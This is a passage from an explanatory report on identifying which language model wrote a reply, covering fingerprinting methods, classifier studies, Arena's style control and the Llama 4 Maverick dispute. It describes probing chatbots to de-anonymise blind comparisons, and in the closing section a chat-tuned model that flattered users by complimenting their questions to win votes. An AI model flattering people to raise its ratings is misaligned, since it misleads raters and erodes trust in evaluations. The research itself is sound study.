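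Checking several replies from the same source can also reduce the false alarms in the earlier illustration. Suppose the detector checks a second reply from the source of each of its 590 flags, and its errors on the two replies are independent. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags but only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a model that writes like the target in one reply is likely to do so in another.

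The 95.3% is a closed-set result. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that stores a numerical signature for each model and looks for the closest match, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models from its training data. When the researchers left a model out of training and only added its signature afterwards, accuracy fell to 81.2%. For open-set attribution, they used another classifier to judge whether a model was in the database, with an accuracy of just over 82%. Handling a newly released model would depend on this classifier.

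Pasquini and colleagues also drew three random sets of 30 everyday prompts, such as requests to rewrite a sentence or find a synonym, and trained the network on the answers. It could still reach 90%, but it needed more replies than with special questions. Because these prompts look like ordinary use, a filter that removes suspicious questions would not catch every attempt.

The researchers also tested a defence that altered the answers to two types of revealing question. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by switching to other types of question. Arena could hardly use this defence, because voters would be judging the altered answers.

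### A successor that starts from the reply

LLMmap did much worse in later tests. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, compared it with their own method on 12 target models, each with 18 system prompts for chatbots such as a shopping assistant, a museum guide and a medical adviser. There were 27 candidates, so chance level was 3.7%. LLMmap identified the right model 36.6% of the time, and AdaptPrint 80.6%.

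AdaptPrint doesn't use a fixed list of questions. Another language model first writes a question that suits the chatbot, for example about comparing two products. The method then makes three comparisons:

1. It puts the same question to every candidate and compares their replies with the chatbot's.
2. It gives the candidates the beginning of the chatbot's reply, asks them to continue it, and compares the results with the real continuation.
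3. It puts a follow-up question to the chatbot and to every candidate, with the first question and the chatbot's reply as context, and compares the new answers.

Each comparison measures similarity in meaning, using embeddings, and overlap in short runs of words. The method picks the candidate with the highest total. The second and third steps are based on the idea that a model should be better at continuing its own text than another model's. In a small trial with four models, Li and colleagues found that each model generally gave a higher probability to its own replies.

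The 80.6% accuracy was reached with three starting questions, which meant six queries to the chatbot. With one starting question, accuracy was between 56.0% and 65.7%. The method did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, mainly because that model often wrote much longer replies and the word-overlap measure penalised the extra text.

LLMmap scored 95.3% and 36.6% under different conditions, so the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one was wrong. The second test used different models, and many of its system prompts were much longer. LLMmap also had reference replies from only one general system prompt, whereas its creators had trained it on many. With references from the other system prompts and only 12 candidates, it reached 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. AdaptPrint's designers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be welcome.

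Another method, ZeroPrint, scored 48.1% on the harder version of the test. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced ZeroPrint, had described identification from outputs alone as still difficult. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports a more extreme case of a result that didn't carry over. Its method was meant to recognise model families from the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) that a service counted in a prompt. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it, but on new data it could assess only half of the pairs it should have matched, and it matched only half of those.

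Neither LLMmap nor AdaptPrint tests its method on Arena. Identification might be easier there because a general chat site has no reason to give its models roles such as museum guide or doctor, and a visitor can send several prompts before voting. But Arena has many more than 27 candidates, and some are unreleased, so nobody outside the company could have collected their replies in advance.

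## Telling five chatbots apart with a trained classifier

A classifier can also learn to tell several chatbots apart by their answers to ordinary questions. Linguists have long applied the same idea to people, using word counts to work out who wrote a disputed text.

*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) treats each language model as an author with its own style. The researchers counted short runs of words, letters and parts of speech in published collections of human and machine writing, then trained a classifier on the counts. On one collection, where the classifier had to choose between a human, ChatGPT and Claude, its F1 score was 0.936 for ChatGPT and 0.920 for Claude. F1 reaches 1 only if the classifier finds all of a model's texts and attributes no others to it. Models from the same family often used parts of speech in similar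 proportions. The texts were about 300 to 500 words long, and the researchers warn that shorter ones may not contain enough evidence.

### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta is a simpler method, which John Burrows, a pioneer of computational stylistics, introduced in 2001. It measures the distance between two texts, or two sets of texts, in four steps:

1. List the most common words in the whole collection.
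2. Work out what percentage of each text these words make up, one word at a time.
3. Turn each percentage into a z-score by subtracting the collection's average for that word and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much texts usually differ.
4. Take the difference between the two texts' z-scores for each word, ignore the minus signs, and average the results.

With n words, the distance between texts A and B is

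Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + |z₂(A) − z₂(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

In an invented example, "the" makes up 5% of an average text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and "sugar" makes up 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

| Text | "the" | z-score | "sugar" | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 5.5% | 1 | 0.2% | −1 |
| Author X | 5.25% | 0.5 | 0.3% | −0.5 |
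| Author Y | 4.5% | −1 | 0.7% | 1.5 |

The anonymous text is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 from author X and (2 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.25 from author Y, so X is the better guess. Without the z-scores, "the" would usually outweigh "sugar" just because it is more common.

In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist describes applying Delta to hundreds of short texts about diabetes written by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from all the ChatGPT texts and 1.49 from the Gemini texts. For a tenth of the Gemini texts, the distances were 0.84 from Gemini and 1.45 from ChatGPT.

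Some differences were easy to see. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite. "High blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

The two models clearly wrote differently about diabetes, but the test was easy. Each sample was part of its own model's full set, which makes its distance from that set a little too small. Each sample also combined many texts, while a voter in a blind comparison has only one or a few replies from each model.

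### The five-chatbot test

Sun and colleagues tested single replies from five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 (from Elon Musk's xAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek). All five date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer models.

The researchers collected the replies through the companies' APIs between November 2024 and February 2025. The prompts came from UltraChat, a large collection of machine-generated dialogues. All five chatbots answered the same prompts, so the classifier couldn't use the topic of a reply to guess its source. The researchers used the same split of 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for every chatbot, so the classifier had not seen any answers to the test prompts.

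The main classifier was the retrained LLM2vec, which read at most the first 512 tokens of each reply. It was 97.1% accurate, getting about 145 of the 5,000 test replies wrong. The older embedding models got between 90.5% and 92.1% right, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good classifier.

Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on two chatbots at a time. These are their accuracies in percent, with a chance level of 50%:

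| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 99.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Claude | – | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Grok | – | – | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Gemini | – | – | – | 99.9 |

ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the hardest pair to tell apart. The classifier also confused them in the five-way test, attributing 3.8% of DeepSeek's replies to ChatGPT and 2.1% of ChatGPT's to DeepSeek. ChatGPT was either the true source or the wrong guess in about five out of six errors in the published breakdown.

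The breakdown also gives the rate of false alarms, which matters a lot if the target is rare. Of the 4,000 test replies that Claude didn't write, the classifier attributed about 7 to Claude, or 0.2%. For ChatGPT, it was about 74 of 4,000, or 1.9%. Someone looking for Claude among these five chatbots would have very few false alarms, but the figures don't cover other models that write like Claude.

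Sun and colleagues repeated the test with four small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The classifier identified the right model 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It got 87.3% right with the base versions of the same models, which can continue a text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. Most of the additional errors came from mixing up Llama and Qwen.

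This suggests that the later training makes models easier to tell apart. But the comparison isn't clean because the base models continued web text instead of answering UltraChat prompts, and used different randomness settings.

The classifier was 92.2% accurate when choosing among ten models (the five chatbots and five smaller models), compared with 10% by chance. Sun and colleagues call this promising, but Arena has many times more models.

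Classifiers distinguished between models much better than between ways of randomly choosing words within the same model. The researchers generated text from Llama 3.1 8B using four common methods of choosing the next token, then trained classifiers to tell each pair of methods apart. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained to distinguish five levels of randomness was 37.9% accurate, which the researchers call marginal, although it is nearly twice the chance level of 20%.

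### New prompts and shorter replies

A classifier that works only on UltraChat prompts would be of little use on a public website. Sun and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on answers to one set of prompts and tested them on answers to another. They ran this test only on the four small assistant models, not on the five chatbots.

Two of the other sets, LmsysChat and WildChat, contain real people's conversations with chatbots. Cosmopedia contains prompts for generating training text. These are the accuracies in percent, with a chance level of 25%:

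| Tested on | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on LmsysChat | Trained on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 96.3 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Cosmopedia | 98.9 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| LmsysChat | 89.9 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| WildChat | 92.4 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 95.7 |

The prompts used for training made little difference. On any test set, a classifier trained on other prompts scored at most 3.7 points lower than one trained on prompts from the same set.

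The test prompts mattered more. Even a classifier trained on LmsysChat scored only 91.8% on it, while every classifier scored at least 97% on Cosmopedia. This may be because LmsysChat's prompts come from real users, who often ask for something short, such as a single fact or a line of code, which leaves little room for a model's habits to show. Cosmopedia's prompts ask for longer pieces of writing. LmsysChat comes from the organisation that started Chatbot Arena, so its results are probably the best guide to how well a classifier would do there.

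Accuracy rose with the length of the text but levelled off after about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. The classifier was right about half the time when it had only the first token of a chatbot's reply.

That seems surprisingly high for one token, but it only requires the chatbots to begin their replies differently. With five equally common sources, the best possible accuracy from the first word alone is

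accuracy = (1/5) × [sum, over all first words, of the largest share that any one chatbot gives to that word]

If all five chatbots began their replies the same way, the sum would be 1 and the accuracy 20%. For 50% accuracy, the sum has to be 2.5. The classifier can reach that even if no chatbot has a first word that the others never use, as long as their most common first words differ enough.

"Certainly" and "sure" were among ChatGPT's most common first words, and "here" was among Claude's. Gemini's included "Elara", presumably the name of a character in its stories. This is one of the few results in the study that a voter could use without a computer, because such openings are easy to notice. However, the openings can change with the next version of the model.

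With only ten training samples, the classifier beat chance, identifying the right chatbot 40.3% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000 samples. Sun and colleagues' classifier used far more text than the Arena detectors, but each of those had to handle only one prompt.

### What identifies the chatbot

To find out which parts of a reply identified its source, Sun and colleagues removed information from the texts and trained new classifiers on what was left. First they removed special characters, including punctuation and formatting marks. Then they put the remaining words in random order, and in a separate test they shuffled the letters. The results, in percent, were:

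| Text | Five chatbots | Four small assistants | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Without special characters | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Chance level | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Removing punctuation and formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy on the chatbots by only two points, so the wording must be enough to identify most replies. Formatting alone also identifies many of them, which means much of the evidence is redundant.

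Shuffling the words more than doubled the classifier's error rate, from 4.9% to 11.1%, so word order helps, though much less than word choice. Some very common words help distinguish the chatbots. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four, perhaps because it tended to write terse lists, which need fewer of these words.

Shuffling the letters removed most of the signal. The five chatbots used the letters of the alphabet in almost identical proportions, as expected for texts in the same language about the same topics. Accuracy after shuffling was 39.1%, nearly twice the chance level. Shuffling doesn't change the length of a reply, which may explain some of the remaining accuracy. LLM2vec, which learned from normal text, may also be bad at analysing scrambled letters, in which case the letters contain more information than this test measured.

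Sun and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It identified the right chatbot 85.5% of the time. LLM2vec reached 88.9% with shuffled words, even though the simpler classifier's word pairs preserve a little of the original order. So at least part of LLM2vec's advantage must come from making better use of the words themselves, rather than their order.

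The regression weights show which clues were strongest. The strongest clues for ChatGPT included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and those for Claude included "here", "according to" and "based on". Many of these are linking phrases that have little to do with the topic.

But some of these clues depend on the prompts. Claude's "according to the text" makes sense only when the user has supplied a text, so a voter who learnt this clue from UltraChat would find it useless for a question about holiday plans.

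Two replies from the same chatbot also shared more words than two replies from different chatbots. Sun and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. For replies to the same prompt, the average score was 0.660 for pairs from the same chatbot and 0.499 for pairs from different ones.

The researchers also tried to describe the differences in plain language. They gave ChatGPT 35 pairs of unlabeled replies, each with one by ChatGPT and one by Claude, and asked it to compare them. It then condensed its comparisons into a short list. According to this list, ChatGPT's replies were detailed and gave more background, while Claude's were direct and kept to the main points. The researchers got much the same description with Claude, Grok or Gemini as the judge.

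These descriptions are easier for a person to use than thousands of word weights. But Sun and colleagues didn't test whether a person or a model could use them to tell which chatbot wrote a new reply. Average differences can be unreliable for judging a single reply, since ChatGPT sometimes writes a short one and Claude a long one.

### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

Classifiers can often identify a chatbot even after another model has rewritten its replies, which suggests that word choice isn't the only clue. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite all the replies in three ways and trained a new classifier on each set. The classifiers identified the right chatbot for 91.4% of the paraphrased replies, 91.8% of the Chinese translations and 58.1% of the one-paragraph summaries.

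An appendix to the published version gives 93.6%, 93.9% and 63.7% for the same three tests. The figures are therefore uncertain by a few points, but both sets show the same pattern.

These accuracies depend on training with rewritten text. The paraphrase classifier was trained on thousands of GPT-4o mini's paraphrases, so it could learn what each chatbot's replies typically looked like after paraphrasing. The results don't measure how well a classifier trained on original replies would do on paraphrased ones.

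McGovern and colleagues tested something closer to that case. They used DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, to attack their detector for machine-written text, and its F1 score fell from 0.992 to 0.761. The detector only had to tell human text from machine text, so its scores aren't comparable with the accuracies for five chatbots, but paraphrasing clearly reduced its performance more.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a reply matters more than its exact words for identifying the source. They illustrate their method with a prompt that asks for a three-sentence joke, and the answers include one about a scarecrow, one about atoms and one about a snail buying a car. The conclusion has some merit, since translating the scarecrow joke into Chinese would change its words but not its subject.

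But a paraphrase or translation can also preserve the number of points, their order and how much space each one gets. A one-paragraph summary removes much of this, and accuracy fell sharply on the summaries. The experiment can't separate a chatbot's preference for certain content from its way of arranging a reply.

### How one model inherits another's style

Sun and colleagues also tested whether training on another model's text, known as synthetic data, passes on the style that a classifier uses.

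In the first experiment, the researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different companies, on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had generated. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

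In these experiments, the training replies affected the final style far more than the model trained on them did. The 98.9% only measures how well the copies can be told apart, so it doesn't quite prove that each copy wrote like its teacher. Comparing each copy with both teachers would test that more directly.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison with other models in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five of these parts of speech. It averages the counts into a profile for each possible teacher, then measures how far the student's replies are from each profile.

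Like Delta, SCOUT corrects for what is normal in the collection. If a student is close to a possible teacher, that means little if most of the other candidates are just as close. The method therefore compares the student's distance from each teacher with the other candidates' distances from that teacher:

score = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / standard deviation of the other candidates' distances

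The lowest score identifies the most likely teacher. For tasks where the true teacher may be missing, SCOUT gives no answer if the two lowest scores are too close together.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and on twelve models that other groups had made by training those two further. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all fourteen with each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly found that R1 wasn't the teacher of the two small models' original versions, from before they were trained on R1's answers. Ten of the twelve descendants were given no more of R1's answers in their later training, so the traits they got from R1 had survived that training.

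All twelve descend from the same two models and share a teacher, so these successes aren't independent. SCOUT was also less reliable on individual prompts, where it picked R1 between 70.8% and 84.5% of the time.

A developer can avoid passing on some of the obvious habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200 answers to mathematics problems. It also cites evidence that a carefully customised prompt can suppress such habits in the answers a developer collects for training. Such a prompt probably suppresses stock phrases better than the small differences in grammar that SCOUT measures.

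One possible explanation for the confusion between ChatGPT and DeepSeek is that DeepSeek's training text contained ChatGPT's replies. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) also found GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 harder to tell apart than other models, and showed DeepSeek-V3 giving its name as ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's replies would also explain both of these results. But the replies could have come from ordinary web pages, so the results don't prove deliberate distillation.

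Training text may make chatbots write differently from one another, even when no other chatbot wrote that text. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell which of five large collections of web text a passage came from, and it was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If companies train on different collections, their models could pick up different habits from the start. Sun and colleagues still consider it an open question how training produces these habits.

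Training one model on another's replies makes misidentification more likely. A small company's model may write like ChatGPT because it learned from ChatGPT's replies, and a classifier that recognises the style would then attribute its text to ChatGPT.

### Models that aren't on the list

Sun and colleagues also tested how their classifier handles replies from a model that wasn't in its training data. They added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data, to the five chatbots. They then trained the classifier on replies from five of the six models and tested it on replies from the sixth.

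When trained without Grok as an option, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, 9.1% to Phi-4, 5.8% to DeepSeek, and the rest to Gemini and Claude. Yet a classifier trained on both Grok and ChatGPT had told them apart 97.7% of the time.

The errors follow from how a closed-set classifier works. It calculates a score s for each candidate and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

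P(candidate i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s₅))

The five probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a model outside the five. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so a reply that matches every candidate poorly can still get a high probability for one of them. Scores of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give the first candidate a probability of 93%, and so do scores of −6, −10, −10, −10 and −10. Refusing to answer when the highest probability is low would catch some unknown models, but not those that resemble one candidate much more than the others.

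When the researchers left Claude or Gemini out of the classifier's training, it also attributed most of that model's replies to ChatGPT. When they left out ChatGPT or DeepSeek, it attributed most of the replies to Phi-4 (55.9% of ChatGPT's and 76.0% of DeepSeek's). Sun and colleagues use these results to estimate which models resemble each other.

That is reasonable as a rough guide, but the closest of the five candidates may still be a poor match. The classifier could be assigning unfamiliar replies to ChatGPT because many models learned from its text. ChatGPT could also have the least distinctive style of the five, so that it gets the replies that lack the marks of the other four. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

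On Arena, a classifier trained on five chatbots would assign one of those five names to every reply, whichever model wrote it. If it labeled most replies from models outside the five as "ChatGPT", that label would be wrong far more often than the 97.1% suggests.

One remedy is to add a class for other models when training the classifier. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) did this with newer models, using texts from Qwen and Llama as the "Unknown" class, and reached an F1 score of 0.951 for that class on held-out texts. But if the training examples for that class also came from Qwen and Llama, those models weren't unknown to the classifier, and it could still misclassify text from another company's model.

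The classifier may also misidentify newer versions of these chatbots. It was trained on replies from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models with the same brand names may write differently. Researchers can collect new replies and train again, as *Beyond Via* (2026) did when it applied Sun and colleagues' code to academic abstracts from several GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models.

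## Formatting, length and tone

A voter can notice headings, bold type, length and tone without special tools, so results based on these features better indicate what a voter could detect than results based on word counts. But these results still come from programs, not voters.

### Layout without the words

Sun and colleagues tested how well a reply's layout alone identifies the model that wrote it. Chatbots format their replies in markdown, a notation in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. The researchers kept six markdown elements (bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks) and replaced the rest of the text with "xxx". A recipe would become a header and a list of "xxx" entries.

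A classifier trained on these skeletons picked the right chatbot out of five 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It did slightly better with the four small assistants, at 77.7%, where chance is 25%.

For the base versions of those four models, accuracy was only 38.5%. That is 13.5 points above chance, a gap far too large to be luck with 4,000 test replies, although Sun and colleagues describe the result as close to chance. Base models mostly write plain text, which leaves little layout to classify. Models probably pick up most of their formatting habits in later assistant training.

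Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many replies with no bold type or headers, while the other four chatbots used them more often. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item and add a header. In one example about marketing, ChatGPT and Claude both gave the advice "Deliver Exceptional Service", but ChatGPT explained it in full sentences while Claude listed a few short points under it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro used far more italics than the other chatbots, and Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern among the small assistants. Google makes both, so a voter who noticed the italics might guess the company correctly but not the model.

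Newer models from the same company don't always format text alike. *LatentMD* (2026) measured mistakes at the boundaries of markdown elements in 16 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On several measures, Claude Sonnet 5's results differ greatly from Claude Opus 4.5's, so a voter who had learnt one model's faults couldn't expect to find them in the other.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) records both whether a reply uses lists or emphasis and how densely it uses them, because presence alone wouldn't distinguish a reply with one bold word from a reply with forty. It ignores punctuation inside numbers, such as the comma in "1,000", so that a reply full of figures doesn't seem to come from a model that uses many commas. It also uses a language model to label stock openings and closings, including invitations to continue the conversation.

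### Asking for plain text or a short reply

The organiser of a blind comparison could try to remove the visible clues by telling every model to write plainly. Sun and colleagues tried two instructions on the four small assistants and ran the classification again on the new replies. These are the accuracies in percent, with a chance level of 25%:

| Added instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3 |
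| One paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0 |
| Plain text, with no bold, italics, lists or other markup | 91.4 |

The error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.0% for short replies and to 8.6% for plain text, but the classifier still identified the model behind more than nine in ten replies.

A plain-text reply can still be identified because it keeps its opening phrase, wording and choice of examples. The short replies contain less evidence, but 100 words is about half the length at which accuracy levelled off in the earlier test, so accuracy should fall only slightly.

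Asking these models for plain text lowered accuracy more than removing the formatting from their ordinary replies did. After the researchers removed all punctuation and markdown from those replies, the classifier was still right 93.8% of the time. If the instruction had changed only the formatting, accuracy should have been at least that high.

The instruction probably also changed what the models wrote. In the researchers' example, someone asks ChatGPT for alternatives to Brie in a recipe. Its ordinary reply was a numbered list of five cheeses, with a description of each. When asked for plain text, it suggested only two cheeses, in two sentences.

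That is a problem for blind comparisons that use such an instruction. Raters would be judging how well each model answers under an unusual restriction, which may hurt some models more than others.

Some formatting habits may also survive in another form. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that em dashes and stock transitions come from the same tendency to structure text as headers and bullet points. On this view, a model that can't use a list will still break up its sentences with dashes. This is plausible, but em dashes can't explain why accuracy stayed so high, because the classifier did well on text with no punctuation.

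### Describing a model's tone

People often describe chatbots as friendly, stiff or preachy. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) made such impressions measurable. It defines a "vibe" as a perceptible way in which two texts can differ, such as formal versus friendly.

Their system, also called VibeCheck, compares two models in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a small sample of paired replies and proposes traits on which they differ.
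2. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, judge which reply in each pair ranks higher on each trait. They judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.
3. The system drops traits on which the judges barely agree, or which barely separate the two models.
4. One logistic regression uses the remaining traits to work out which model wrote which reply, and another uses them to predict which reply the rater preferred.
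5. GPT-4o looks at the pairs that the first regression got wrong and proposes more traits.

The measure of how well a trait separates models A and B is

separation = (pairs where A ranks higher − pairs where B ranks higher) / all pairs

If the judges found A friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs and B friendlier in 20, with 30 ties, the separation would be 0.30. VibeCheck drops traits that score below 0.05.

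Dunlap and colleagues first compared VibeCheck's findings with those of people. An earlier project had recruited 200 people to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the differences they had found, such as ChatGPT's formality and longer answers. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts, which is hard to detect from tone.

The main test used Chatbot Arena battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier than its opponents, used more bold and italics, gave more examples and commented less on ethics. It also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often.

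These traits identified which reply was Llama's 80% of the time and predicted the vote 61% of the time, where chance is 50% for both. A generic list of ten traits, which GPT-4o wrote without looking for differences between these models, scored 72% and 61%. So the tailored traits were better for identifying the model, but hardly any better for predicting the vote.

The researchers ran the same method on three other tasks. These are the accuracies in percent:

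| Task | Models | Identity | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Command X and TNLG v2 | 71.3 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o and Llama 405B | 97.1 | 72.8 |
| Image captions | GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.1 | 89.0 |

The preferences in this table came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as judges, not from people. They preferred GPT-4o's mathematics answers 76% of the time and Command X's summaries 71% of the time. If the test pairs had the same split, a program that always chose the usual winner would have predicted the judges' preferences better than the regression on both tasks.

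The identity figures don't have this problem, and they vary widely between pairs of models. Llama 405B put its mathematics under headings such as "Step 1", while GPT-4o wrote continuous explanations, so they were easy to tell apart. On Arena, by contrast, identification was harder on science and coding prompts than on writing prompts, with accuracies of 65% and 74% after one round of finding traits. A technical question can therefore make a model harder to recognize by its tone or easier to recognize by its layout, depending on the models.

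VibeCheck's 80% accuracy is well below that of Sun and colleagues' classifiers at telling two chatbots apart, even though VibeCheck is given both replies at once. The tests used different models and prompts, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the methods. But it fits the earlier finding that much of a model's fingerprint lies in details people wouldn't think to describe.

Dunlap and colleagues write that people who use several models for a long time can often tell which one wrote a reply. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because language models scored the traits and a regression made the guesses. The researchers also say that the cheaper judge models were often wrong and that running VibeCheck again can produce different traits.

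How a model's tone is described also depends on which model it is compared with. Llama 3 70B seemed casual next to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of small assistants, ChatGPT described Llama 3.1 8B as formal and factual next to Gemma 2. A voter who had only heard that Llama is friendly could easily pick the wrong reply as Llama's.

### How Arena corrects for style

Arena calls its correction for length and formatting "style control". As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, it adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

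P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The z terms measure how much the replies differ in length, lists, headers and bold type, and each γ is the weight of one feature. The software estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes.

Each difference is relative to the total for the two replies, before a final normalisation:

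z = normalised value of (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

This makes 520 tokens against 500 a small difference (20/1,020, or about 0.02) and 40 against 20 a large one (20/60, or about 0.33).

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a reply one unit longer on the normalised scale has a 56% chance of winning, while a reply one unit higher in lists has about a 51% chance. When the researchers left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long replies tend to contain more lists.

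The correction moved some models a long way. These are their overall ranks before and after it:

| Model | Original | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Both Claude models rose, and correcting for markdown alone helped Claude 3 Opus much more than correcting for length alone did. This fits the sparse formatting that Sun and colleagues found in a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That formatting helped a classifier recognise Claude, but it also seems to have lost Claude votes.

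Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the correction. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-point scale, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these users had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and liked the chatbots that did it.

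Both corrections rely on past votes, not on an experiment that varied only the style. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and the regression can't fully separate that from a preference for length. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

Style control changes only the ranking, so voters in a blind comparison still see the headings, emojis and friendly tone, and can use them to guess the model.

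Arena's regression for style doesn't remove the effect of a correct guess. If some voters recognise Claude by its terse lists and vote for it because they like Anthropic, Claude gets more votes than the general effect of short, plain replies would predict, and the regression attributes most of the excess to Claude's strength. To correct for this, Arena would need to know which voters had recognised the model, which its four voting buttons don't record.

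### Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025

The best-known dispute about style on Arena concerned Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version the public could download.

The version on Arena was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed the Maverick they downloaded would be the same model, but soon noticed that it lacked the Arena version's expressive, emoji-filled replies.

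LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also promised to add the public version to the site and update its policies.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the word "experimental" in the model's name. But Meta gave no notice that the score didn't apply to the public model. Meta told reporters that it had been trying out different versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

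LMArena also published more than 2,000 battles, with the prompts, replies and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's replies in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the two versions directly and scored each trait, with positive scores meaning the trait was stronger in the Arena version. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96), and had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). It was also more likely to compliment the user's question (0.92) and less formal (−0.37). The scores for refusing to answer and for suggesting illegal activities were close to zero, so the two versions differed mainly in style.

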